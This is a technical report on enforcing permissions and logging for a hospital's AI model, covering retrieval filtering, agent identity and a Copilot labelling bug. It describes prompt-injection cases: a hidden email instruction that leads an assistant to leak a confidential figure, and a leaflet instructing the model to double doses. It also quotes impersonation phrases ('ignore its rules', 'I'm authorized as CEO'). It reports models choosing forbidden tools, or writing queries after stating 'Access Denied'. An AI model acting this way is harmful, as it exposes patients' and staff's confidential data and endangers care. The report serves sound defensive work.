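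NIST is still working out what to recommend. In a February concept paper, it asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines several sources. It received more than 600 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at an industry conference that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

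*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten NIST principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not yet meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples, but in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST also intends to write separate control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

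The February paper excludes RAG, so this work may help the hospital more with its email tool than with its document search. ExecutiveGov reports a more immediate problem that participants raised at NIST's May workshop. Disconnecting one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several services. The hospital can prepare by making the assistant's own identity revocable in one step. After revocation, the identity service issues no more tokens in the assistant's name, and existing tokens expire within five minutes.

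## Enforcing document permissions when the model answers

When the nurse asks a question, the hospital group's search service receives a short-lived token that identifies her and the assistant. The service must return the ten most useful passages that she is allowed to open. Software that ranks text by similarity doesn't check permissions, so the closest match to a question about a colleague's sick leave can be the personnel file that contains the answer.

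### From file to answer in six steps

1. The indexing program cuts a file into passages and stores the file's access list with each one. If it can't read the access list, it leaves the file out.
2. When a question arrives, the search service reads the user's identity from the token and asks the identity service for her current groups.
3. The service turns those groups into a filter, such as "open to all staff, to cardiology or to ward nurses".
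4. It searches for the ten closest passages among those that pass the filter.
5. It checks the ten against the file store's own access lists, which may have changed since step 1, and builds the prompt from the passages that remain.
6. The model writes the answer, and the program stores the list of passages with it.

If q is the question, u the user, p a passage and θ (theta) a threshold for relevance, the search may return only

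{p : relevance(q, p) > θ and u ∈ readers(p)}.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested what happens without the second condition. They set up one search system for three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and asked it 300 questions seeking another department's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. They also tried 90 prompts with injected instructions, such as a false claim to be somebody else. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another department's data, and with it none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds, most of it for a round trip to the authentication server, while the model took between half a second and seven seconds to answer.

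The test was easy because each document belonged to a single department and the researchers assumed that the ownership data was correct. But the result for injected prompts should carry over to harder cases, because the check does not depend on the prompt's content. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) makes this an explicit design rule. Its gate grants or denies access before the model receives any data, without using the text of the request. The gate checks both the user's role and her relationship to the document, much like the hospital's rule that a nurse must work on the patient's ward.

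The check also has to run on the search server. Arceo and Narsing got the same zero when the user's own program called the filtered search, but a modified program could call the unfiltered one instead.

A hospital takes a risk if it gives the model everything and relies on filtering the answers. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an output guard removed any run of words copied from a protected source, which cut the copying of 20-token passages to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model, because the model had paraphrased them.

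### Filtering before and after the search

The simplest way to add permissions to an existing search is to fetch the ten closest passages and then drop any the user may not read. How well this works depends on how much of the index the user may read. If the readable passages are spread evenly through the index, the results are as follows.

| Share the user may read | Readable passages in the top 10, on average | Chance that none is readable | Passages to fetch for 10 readable ones, on average |
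|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | Almost zero | 11 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |

The hospital's main index is in the first row, because only 5% of its passages are confidential. If the group later adds team folders and mailboxes, of which a typical employee may read 5%, six questions in ten would return no readable passages. Fetching 200 passages would yield ten readable ones on average, but fewer than ten about 45% of the time. The search has to fetch about 310 for a 95% chance of getting at least ten readable ones.

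Permissions are rarely spread evenly, so the average can mislead even in the first row. When the nurse asks about sick leave, the ten closest passages may all come from personnel files she isn't allowed to read. The filter then drops all ten, and she never gets the general sick leave policy, which ranked eleventh. Filtering before the search would have included the policy in her results.

Arceo and Narsing measured how late filtering affects recall, the share of the best readable passages that the search returns. With 100 passages in the index, recall for the top five was perfect. With 50,000, it was 0.002. No forbidden text leaked in either case, but the larger system was practically useless. Its users would probably conclude that the documents did not exist, which makes this failure harder to notice than a leak. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*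 (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) points out that a clinical search that misses a readable record can change a treatment decision.

The risk to secrecy from filtering after retrieval is less clear. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 studies of protection for document search, cite a finding that systems which retrieve first and filter afterwards expose unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with the same order, but they counted only text returned to the user. The two results are compatible if the 86.1% figure includes passages that the system fetched and the filter then removed. Those passages still matter because a ranking model or an error log between the search and the filter would handle text that the user is not allowed to read.

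### What the filter costs in speed and storage

Filtering first is harder than it sounds because of how vector databases search. Comparing a question with millions of vectors takes time, so most databases link each passage to similar ones in a graph. The search moves along the links towards the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far, perhaps 100 of them for ten results. If the graph also contains passages that the user may not read, the list has to be longer. Han and colleagues call the multiplier the inflation factor:

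λ = passages in the index / passages in the index that the user may read, rounded up.

For a user who may read 5%, λ is 20, and the list grows from 100 candidates to 2,000. They estimate the cost of a search as

cost = a · log N + b · λ · L + c,

where N is the number of passages, L is the normal length of the list, and a, b and c are constants measured on the machine. The size of the index hardly matters, while the cost of the list grows in proportion to λ.

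The opposite approach is to build a separate index for each role. Each search then covers only passages the user may read, but the database stores every shared passage several times. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on a million Wikipedia paragraphs with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. Separate indexes for each role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared one, and separate indexes for each combination of roles took up to 408 times. The paper's own system groups roles with similar access and copies only some passages. When users could read 3.6% of the paragraphs on average, it was up to six times faster than a filtered shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. When they could read 28.5%, even a separate index for every role was hardly faster than the shared one.

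Han and colleagues then built a rival system, VEDA, which groups passages with the same readers into blocks and then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit. The table shows how many searches per second each approach handled on one computer, with a normal list of 100 candidates.

| Approach | Storage, relative to one index | Two million texts | 212,000 book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 1 | 4.5 | 33 |
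| HoneyBee | about 1.1 | 60 | 373 |
| VEDA | about 1.1 | 3,010 | 3,158 |
| One index per role | 5.3 (texts), 15.1 (reviews) | 5,788 | 3,050 |

These tests put the shared index at a disadvantage because they picked roles at random, so a role with almost no files got as many searches as a large one. In a test on a million image vectors, giving larger roles more searches raised the shared index's speed from 24 to 89 searches a second and lowered VEDA's from 2,024 to 1,462. Speed alone can also mislead, since a rival method called ACORN-1 was about as fast as VEDA on the images but found fewer than 40% of the right results. Each team also tested its own method against someone else's, a practice that Liu and colleagues found throughout the field.

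The hospital needs only about 2.8 searches a second, so it can use a simpler method. For users who may read more than 80% of the data, Han and colleagues suggest an ordinary shared index with a filter. This fits the hospital's main index, provided that the search extends its list until it has ten readable passages. For the team folders, the service could look up the passages the user may read and compare the question with each one. If the folders hold four million passages, a user's 5% is 200,000. At 1,000 four-byte numbers each, their vectors take up 800 MB, which a server that reads 20 GB a second scans in 40 milliseconds. This exact comparison misses no matches, and at 2.8 searches a second it would keep the server busy about 11% of the time. A bank with thousands of searches a second would need something like VEDA.

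### When permissions change

The access lists in the index are copies. If the hospital refreshes them every night, a person who loses access to a file could still find its passages for up to 24 hours, so step 5 checks the final ten passages against the file store itself. At 100,000 prompts a day, that is a million checks, or about 28 a second over ten hours. The check catches every removed permission. It doesn't help someone who gained access this morning, because the filter has already used the old list to exclude the passage, but she only has to wait until the next refresh.

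In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) propose keeping vectors and permissions in one database so that neither lags behind the other. On 50,000 documents, this cut the time for searches within one customer's data by 74% and ended leaks between customers, which had occurred in 0.2% of queries according to Liu and colleagues. The design is sensible but solves only part of the hospital's problem, because the original access lists are in the file store and the database still holds a copy.

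Systems that duplicate passages have to update every copy when permissions change. VEDA keeps a map of where each block is stored, so removing a role's access to a passage changes only the affected parts. Han and colleagues describe this procedure but do not test it at length, and they list handling a steady flow of permission removals as future work.

Deletion can also be incomplete, because many databases mark a deleted vector as removed but leave it in the graph until somebody rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers with access to the index partly reconstructed text from such vectors. The overlap with the original was 0.207 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. For clinical notes it was only 0.009, even without any defence, because the reconstruction tool worked poorly on medical language. A better tool might recover more, so the hospital should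 rebuild the index after it deletes anything sensitive.

Liu and colleagues also report that some defences for linked documents remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Stored answers and summaries of several sources

The assistant could save computing time by storing answers and reusing them when a question is repeated. But a manager and a receptionist may both type "Who is on long-term sick leave?", and if the program matched only the question, the receptionist would get the manager's answer. To prevent this, the program uses the list of passages from step 6 to check that the new user may read every passage the stored answer is based on. If not, it runs a new search.

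The same problem arises in a long conversation with a single user. If a nurse loses access to a folder at noon, passages retrieved from it that morning may still be in her conversation, and the assistant sends them to the model with each new question. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn. Tool results, such as those from a database query run an hour ago, need the same check.

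A stored summary needs an access list of its own as well as a classification level. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, an independent researcher's paper, uses the same logic as the all-documents rule for fine-tuning:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n).

Suppose the assistant summarises the month's incident reports from cardiology, surgery and the pharmacy. Each department may read only its own reports, so perhaps only the patient safety manager may read the summary. Liu also allows the program to write a separate summary for each department, or an authorised person to explicitly open a particular summary to more readers. If the program can't establish who may read a source, it stores no summary.

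Liu's paper describes a permission check for assistants that remember conversations with several people. The check admits a stored item only if everyone currently present may see it, and admits only public items if it can't identify somebody. In 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories, a search without the check put forbidden items into 82% of the texts sent to the model. With the check, none of 200,000 such texts contained one. Recall for the top five results also rose by 0.30, because items about other people no longer took up places in the list. The histories were artificial, and Liu's guarantee holds only if the program correctly identifies the people present and every route from memory to the model goes through the check.

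### When the answer goes to somebody else

So far, the person who asks has also been the person who reads the answer. With an email assistant, the user asks for a draft that somebody else will read. Even if the hospital applies the doctor's permissions correctly, it could still send an outside clinic text drawn from a file that only the doctor may open.

Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated such a leak. An outside sender emailed an employee and hid an instruction in the message. When she asked her assistant to draft a reply, it searched her mailbox, found the revenue of a confidential project and worked the figure into the draft in a form that looked harmless. She reviewed the draft, noticed nothing and sent it, so the outsider learned the figure without having access to her mailbox. The paper describes a single worked example and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible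 but not how often it would succeed.

The assistant cannot tell from the wording alone whether a request for the figure is legitimate. The employee's own manager might ask the same question by email. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look at who will receive the answer. If P is the set of everyone involved, a passage may go into the prompt only if

P ⊆ readers(passage).

P includes the author, the recipient and anybody copied in. For a shared document, it includes everyone allowed to open it, since a hidden instruction in the draft can make the assistant use the files of whoever next asks it for help. The rule also covers the model. If the recipient isn't entitled to use the hospital's fine-tuned model, the assistant has to switch to a general one. Disguise no longer helps the attacker, because the confidential figure never reaches the model.

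The rule is strict when the recipient works for another organization. An outside clinic can open almost nothing on the hospital's file store, so the assistant could use only the email thread and public documents. A cardiologist who wants to send the clinic a patient's latest scan report needs an exception. Bhatt and colleagues allow one if the email's author explicitly agrees, but an assistant that sends email by itself must leave out the restricted text.

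Consent can work quite differently from the human review that failed in the demonstration. The employee reviewed a finished draft in which the figure was disguised. The hospital's assistant can show the cardiologist the names of the files it would use before it writes anything. She would expect to see the scan report, and she would probably wonder why a reply about an appointment needed the department's budget. This works only if the list is short and the program, rather than the model, produces it.

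The recipients can also change after the assistant has written the draft. Once the hospital's assistant has read outside text, it leaves sending to the mail program. If the cardiologist adds another address there, the mail program has to repeat the assistant's check, which ran before the address was added.

### How Copilot ignored its labels

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot failed to apply a correctly set data loss prevention (DLP) policy. Microsoft's customers can use these policies to stop software from using or sharing data that carries a sensitivity label. One kind tells Copilot to leave out any email or document with a chosen label. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the failure.

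Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a policy forbidding it. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders; other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably include the incoming mail quoted below them, so the summaries may also have included other people's words.

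Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. In a longer statement, reported in UNB's *Copilot error*, the company said the user had written the emails and access controls had stayed in place. It accepted that Copilot had not behaved as intended. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident database entry dated 18 February, refers to privacy breaches, but its summary is AI-generated, so the wording is weak evidence against Microsoft's account.

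If Microsoft is right, the harm was limited because people saw only summaries of their own mail. Office 365 IT Pros rejects the argument that drafts matter less because nobody else has received them, answering that "a policy is a policy". Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, likewise treats the case as a failure of enforcement. Their position is stronger because the policy was meant to keep Copilot from processing the messages at all, whoever was asking. A hospital could have relied on the policy to keep patient letters away from an outside AI service, and the service would still have processed them even if only each letter's author saw the summary.

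Microsoft's published explanation doesn't make clear whether the error had always been there or came with an update, so nobody outside the company can tell how long it lasted. Office 365 IT Pros asked for a report on this and remarked that the Sent Items folder seems easy to test. After the fix, the author sent a labelled message about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply still reveals that a document exists, which could matter if a nurse asked about plans to close her ward. The hospital's assistant should give the same answer whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist.

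The label check was a deterministic control, and it failed because Copilot could reach two folders without applying it. The same can happen in any system where each tool has to apply the filter itself. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) notes that with n tools and m protected tables, developers can forget the filter in n × m places, and that a forgotten filter produces no error message. With eight tools and twelve tables, there are 96 such places. If each independently has a 1% chance of lacking the filter, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%.

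The paper's remedy is to move the filter from the tools into the database. The assistant's account can read filtered views of the tables but not the tables themselves. If a developer forgets the filter or an attacker bypasses it, the database rejects the query and somebody notices the error. Some databases offer this directly as row-level security. For others, the hospital has to create a view for each protected table and change the accounts on a live database, which needs formal approval and careful testing. This is a reasonable effort for the index and the hospital's own databases. With a bought product like Copilot, the hospital can't move the check, but it can put a labelled test message in every folder and ask Copilot for it after each update.

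## Can the model itself enforce user roles?

The search filter can't block facts the model learned in training, or stop the model from combining two permitted documents into a diagnosis neither contains. Several research groups have therefore proposed that the model should take account of who is asking and refuse to reveal what that person may not see. The hospital group's assistant would then refuse to tell a nurse a colleague's salary, but would give the figure to a payroll officer who asked the same question.

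### Telling the model who is asking

The simplest method is to write the user's role and its rules into the standing instructions. An administrator can then change a rule by editing a sentence, but the rules reach the model through the same channel as the user's question. The alternative is training. Engineers show the model the same question with several different roles, followed by the answer if the role is entitled to it and by a refusal if not. Almheiri and colleagues state the aim roughly like this:

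response(question, role) = the usual answer if question ∈ allowed(role), otherwise a refusal.

In this scheme, allowed(role) contains the role's own questions and those of every role below it in the hierarchy. This suits a sales company better than a hospital, where the chief executive should not read patients' notes.

If the model enforced user roles, the hospital could write permissions as ordinary sentences and perhaps train on confidential files, which the all-documents rule now excludes. *LLMAC* (2026) proposes using a language model as a single decision layer that combines roles, attributes and permissions set by a file's owner.

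### Disclosures and wrong refusals

Almheiri and colleagues invented two companies with 20 roles each. In one, 19 people report directly to the chief executive, and the other has four departments. The researchers had a model write questions and answers for each role. They also sorted an existing collection of general questions by topic and assigned the topics to roles. This produced odd rules. For example, a marketing associate may learn which train is the fastest in the world, but the head of HR may not.

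The study compared three methods. In the first, a small BERT-family classifier, which sorts text rather than writing it, decides whether to grant a request. In the second, a fine-tuned language model makes the same decision. In the third, role-conditioned generation, a fine-tuned language model directly writes either the answer or a refusal. Each data set had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. Of the test questions, 500 were permitted, 300 came from real roles without permission, 100 from roles outside the company and 100 from garbled roles, such as "01.02" instead of "1.2".

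The best small classifier reached 90% accuracy, but it granted 18.9% of the requests that real roles had no permission to make and refused 4.7% of the permitted ones. The 90% appears to cover only 800 of the 1,000 questions, since (500 × 4.7% + 300 × 18.9%) / 800 gives an error rate of 10%. The other 200 include the garbled roles, which this classifier rejected only 49% of the time.

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) enforce roles without any training. A language model, given written role descriptions and a few worked examples, filters both the assistant's input and its output. In between, the system adds the role to the search query and checks the answer against the retrieved text. They tested it on the game Dungeons & Dragons, with character classes as roles, so a wizard may read about the Fireball spell but not about healing. The test had 389 questions, 261 of which the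 system was supposed to block. For comparison, they ran a conventional filter that matches the user's role against each document's tags.

Suppose that 500 of the hospital's 100,000 daily prompts ask for data the user is not allowed to see. With a 1% error rate on these requests, the assistant would disclose such data five times a day, or 1,825 times a year. The table applies the measured rates to the same 500 requests. The *ARBITER* percentages follow from its published precision and recall.

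| Method | Forbidden requests granted | Permitted requests refused | Disclosures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (Almheiri and colleagues, sorted questions) | 18.9% | 4.7% | 95 |
| Language model as classifier (same study, generated questions) | 25.2% | 2.0% | 126 |
| Role-conditioned generation (same study, generated questions) | 31.2% | 5.3% | 156 |
| *ARBITER* filters (Lorenzo and colleagues) | 9% | 28% | 45 |
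| Conventional tag filter (same test as *ARBITER*) | 2% | 25% | 10 |

The rates are rough, and the language-model classifier's 25.2% varied by about 24 percentage points between runs and company structures. The refusal rates would probably be lower at the hospital, because most staff ask about things that everybody may read. The disclosure rates are harder to dismiss, because the hospital's forbidden requests would come from employees with real roles, and the models struggled with requests like these. They rejected nearly all requests from outsiders, but outsiders can't sign in to the hospital's assistant.

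Even the conventional filter made mistakes. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute them to a relevance threshold that discarded the right document, and to an answering model that had already learned about the game in training and did not follow its instructions. A hospital that trained its model on restricted files would have the second problem. They conclude that the gap between their system and the conventional filter may be unacceptable for classified documents or highly regulated finance. They did not measure the delay that the extra filters add.

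Which filter worked better depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-14B, the input filter alone caught 60% of forbidden questions and the output filter alone caught 87%. With DeepSeek-r1, the input filter caught 85% and the output filter 44%. A hospital that replaced its model would have to test its filters again.

### Longer rules lead to more mistakes

Database permissions are precise enough to check every decision a model makes. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) defined four roles for each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. The most privileged role may read everything, and the least privileged may read only a few harmless tables. The model receives a question in English and must either write the database query or refuse.

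The researchers tried three designs. In the simplest, one model reads the rules, writes the query and checks it against them. In the two-step design, one model writes the query and another checks it. In the third, engineers fine-tune a model on examples with roles attached. The researchers scored each design by its F1, which combines the share of its refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests it refused; a perfect score is 1.

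On Spider, adding the checking step raised GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.88 and the weaker Mistral-7B from 0.60 to 0.87, both without worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning Mistral raised its score further, to 0.93, but the model had been trained on Spider's databases. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer rules, it scored only 0.66, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the two-step design. A model trained on a hospital's current permissions will probably make more mistakes when the hospital adds a department. Almheiri and colleagues also leave role changes after training to future work.

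Every design performed worse with long rules. On BIRD, the two-step check scored 0.90 with short rules, which averaged about 2,700 characters, and 0.69 with long ones of about 22,700. The published rate of wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5% to 33%, but these rates are hard to trust because the paper also reports a recall of 0.974 for the same long rules. By the paper's own definition, that recall means the check refused 97% of forbidden queries, which contradicts the 33%. One figure may count permissions where the other counts refusals, so the trend is better supported than the size of the increase.

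A test that only looks for refusals could easily miss some failures. Smaller models occasionally began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway. In large databases, models also invented column names, so the query no longer matched the rule that should have stopped it.

Klisura and colleagues produced their correct answers with an ordinary program that compares the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. The hospital can run such a program on every query the assistant writes, and the database can enforce the same limits itself, so a model-based check adds little here.

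### Changing the computation inside the model

Documents that mix permitted and restricted text are a harder case. A patient record may contain a bill that the accountant needs and a diagnosis that she doesn't. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to control which parts of such a text the model uses.

As a language model works, it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word fragment. Sun and colleagues gave models the same question and record with different permission statements and compared the hidden states. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method learns these directions and then adjusts each hidden state h along them:

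h′ = h + α · Rᵀ(W·R·h + b − R·h).

R picks out the permission-related directions, W and b are small sets of numbers learned for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the correction. The model's own weights do not change.

The test data came from a medical record system with about 16,000 documents and four roles, including medical practitioners and accountants. Each role had four permission levels that determined which fields an answer could include. Leakage is the share of answers that disclosed information beyond the user's permission level, and quality is an F1 score for the permitted facts in the answer.

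| | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| *PERMIT* | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

These are the best results of any method here, and the correction added less than 0.2 seconds to an answer of about two seconds. Even if a model leaks nothing in 1,000 test answers, its true leak rate could be as high as 0.3% with 95% confidence, which means up to 1.5 disclosures a day at 500 forbidden requests a day. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee against leaks.

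*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a check inside the model. It trains the model to write out, before each answer, which permissions the request requires, which the user has and whether they match. It reports almost no successful unauthorised requests with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy at choosing tools stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 3 to 10 points.

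One method attaches a permission label to each retrieved document and tool, and the model has to confirm that the user holds all the required permissions. Code can compare two lists of labels without error, so the method is more interesting for knowledge stored in the model's weights, where there is no document to label.

### Users who claim to be someone else

Employees can lie to a model about their role. Almheiri and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" to forbidden questions. Their classifier, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, resisted 70% of these attempts on average. After training on similar examples, it resisted 87% on average, ranging from 70% to 98% across data sets. The training and test phrases used the same kinds of trick, so an unfamiliar kind might succeed more often.

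Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama, telling it to ignore its rules or pretend the user was an administrator. Leakage was 14.0% with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with *PERMIT*. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers warn that a stronger attacker might get through.

For agents, the equivalent mistake is using a forbidden tool. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to cause this mistake, with a prompt that listed the allowed tools and banned all others. Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen2.5 7B in 37.0%. When a small program outside the model removed forbidden tools from the list the model received, the rate was necessarily zero. The program added about 1.5 milliseconds.

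The test was harsher than normal use because the models had to pick a tool. In a separate test, the models could decline, and the allowed tools couldn't fulfil the requests. Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, while Llama did so in only 13%, despite scoring better in the forced test. A hospital therefore can't infer from one test how a model will behave in another.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026; the newest was Haiku 4.5. Larger and newer models may follow rules better, but they would still have to judge whether a claim in the prompt is true. Code avoids that judgment by taking the user's role from the hospital's signed token.

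### Where a model-based check helps

Bhatt and colleagues want code to enforce access at every stage. Li and colleagues object that outside defences are cut off from the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues object that access control decides what reaches the model but not how the model uses it, which is a fair criticism in the case of the accountant and the patient record. Even so, they present their method as a way to strengthen existing access control, not to replace it, and Klisura and colleagues recommend combining models with outside checks. Much of the disagreement disappears if code decides first and the model can only withhold more:

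answer allowed = code permits it AND the model-based check does not object.

A user who fools the model still cannot get anything the code has withheld. The model-based check causes extra refusals, so the hospital should use it only for tasks that code does badly.

Free text is the clearest example. A transport coordinator may need to know from a discharge letter that a patient uses a wheelchair, but not her psychiatric history. Code can release or withhold the whole letter, while a method like *PERMIT* could leave out the history. If the history is in a separate database field, however, code should remove it before the model sees the record.

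A model-based filter can also catch mistakes in the access lists. Suppose wrongly shared files cause 20 disclosures a day, and the code permits them all because it follows the lists. A filter that caught 91% would find 18. If it also flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless answers, fewer than 2% of its flags would be real, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. Restricting the filter to the 2,000 answers a day that draw on HR and finance folders would cut the false alarms to about 20. Reviewers could check those flags and correct the lists.

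Topics that the hospital bars for everyone are easier for a model to block, because the check doesn't depend on the user's role. Almheiri and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about politics, weapons and similar subjects, and it refused more than 99% of them. None of the experiments tested whether a model can detect a diagnosis that can be inferred only by combining two permitted documents, although catching such cases is one of the best reasons to have the model check.

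Models can also draft the rules that code then enforces, but the drafts need testing. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote rules in a single attempt, 62.5% of the rules meant to deny access were wrong. Typically, the faulty draft refused access by default but contained no explicit prohibition. Such a file passes the usual syntax checks, so an engineer has to test each rule with a request it should refuse.

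## Logging interactions so that an incident can be reconstructed

Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant quoted her an anticoagulant dose twice what the ward protocol allows for patients with poor kidney function. She has closed the window and only roughly remembers what she typed. To find out what went wrong, and whether anyone else got the same answer, the hospital group needs a record its software made at the time. ANSSI wants investigators to be able to reconstruct an event fully from the logs. It also treats accountability as a security requirement, so the record has to name the person or program behind each action.

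### Where a wrong dose can come from

ANSSI lists six things to log, and any of them could explain the wrong dose:

1. The user's question. The nurse may have typed the name of a different drug.
2. The processing before the question reaches the model. The program may have shortened her question for the search and dropped the words about kidney function.
3. Calls to plugins. The connector to the patient records may have returned another patient's test results.
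4. Calls for additional data. The search may have found last year's protocol or an outside supplier's leaflet.
5. The output filter's changes. The filter may have deleted a sentence about kidney function because it looked like a patient's details.
6. The answer. It may have been correct, and the nurse misread it.

If all six items are in order, the mistake came from the model. An investigator can reach that conclusion only by ruling out the other causes, so one missing item can leave the question unresolved.

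The hospital should also log refused and failed requests. Otherwise, if an attacker needed 300 attempts to get past a filter, the log would show only the last one. The hospital should also log changes to the filters, standing instructions, index and logging settings, because an intruder with administrator rights may start by switching off the logging.

### The question and the text sent to the model

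The nurse typed about 50 characters, but the model received about 32 KB, including the standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the retrieved passages. ANSSI wants the logs to record what the user typed separately from the full input to the model.

A log that holds only the user's question, or only the combined text sent to the model, can mislead an investigator. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's system about a dose, and the system adds a supplier's leaflet containing a hidden instruction to double every dose. If the hospital logged only the nurse's question, the model would seem to have invented the dose. If it logged only the combined text, the instruction would appear in the same block as her question, and an investigator might conclude that she had typed it. The log should therefore store each part separately, with its origin.

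The log should also store the combined text exactly as the model received it. Programs often cut passages to fit a length limit, so the search may have found the right protocol even though the crucial line never reached the model.

### A record of one question

This is how the hospital's record of the nurse's question might look. All the details are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 |
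| Request and conversation | Request 7f3a; conversation 88120, third question |
| User | Staff number 20417 |
| Role at that moment | Nurse, cardiology, on shift |
| Program and token | Assistant 4.2; token 5519 for document search, read only, expires 09:19:07 |
| Question | "What anticoagulant dose for poor kidney function?" |
| Processing before the model | Input filter 12 let it through; search text "anticoagulant dose renal impairment" |
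| Standing instructions | Version 31 |
| Passages sent | Eight from ward protocol 114, version 7 (internal); one from supplier leaflet 62, version 1 (public, outside text) |
| Permission decisions | Search filter allowed ten passages; final check dropped one from incident report 208 (confidential), because the nurse lost access at 08:50 |
| Text sent to the model | Full text, 32 KB, and its hash |
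| Model | Requested "ward assistant"; version 2026-11 answered; hash of the model file |
| Tool calls | Draft email to the ward pharmacist; not sent |
| Output filter | Filter 9 removed one phone number |
| Answer | Full text before and after filtering; level internal |

The record must show the role the nurse held at 09:14, since she may have changed wards by the time anyone investigates. It contains the token's number but not the token itself, because anyone reading the log could use the token until it expired. The hash of the model file lets an investigator match the answer to the version the clinical safety lead approved.

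A commercial product can record some of this information. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records contain an identifier for each file or email that Copilot used, along with its sensitivity label, the action taken (such as read or modify), any policy that blocked access, and whether a detector found injected instructions. The records also contain the model's name and version, but only message numbers for prompts and answers, not their text.

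Each service should log its own part of the interaction. The search service can record every passage it returned, whereas a model that has to list its sources may leave some out.

### One identifier across all services

The interface, identity service, search service, model server and mail connector each keep their own log. To link these logs, the interface gives each question a random identifier, which every service records and passes on with its calls. Each step also gets its own number and records the number of the step that called it, so an investigator can arrange the steps as a tree even if the services' clocks show different times. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a common format for passing on the identifier and step numbers. A separate conversation identifier links the nurse's three questions.

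Without a shared identifier, investigators would have to match the logs by time, and at 2.8 prompts a second, any five-second window contains about 14 prompts. The interface must also ignore any identifier sent by the user's device, or a modified program could attach its actions to somebody else's request.

No finished open standard covers these records yet. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. A span is the record of one step, such as a call to a model. The conventions give standard names to fields for the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, and the input and output text.

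Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record the text of prompts and answers by default, and OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to contain personal information. A hospital using the default settings would know which model answered a nurse and how long the answer was, but would have no record of the answer itself. The fields for a model call also don't include the user's role, the documents' sensitivity labels or the permission decisions, so the hospital would have to add those.

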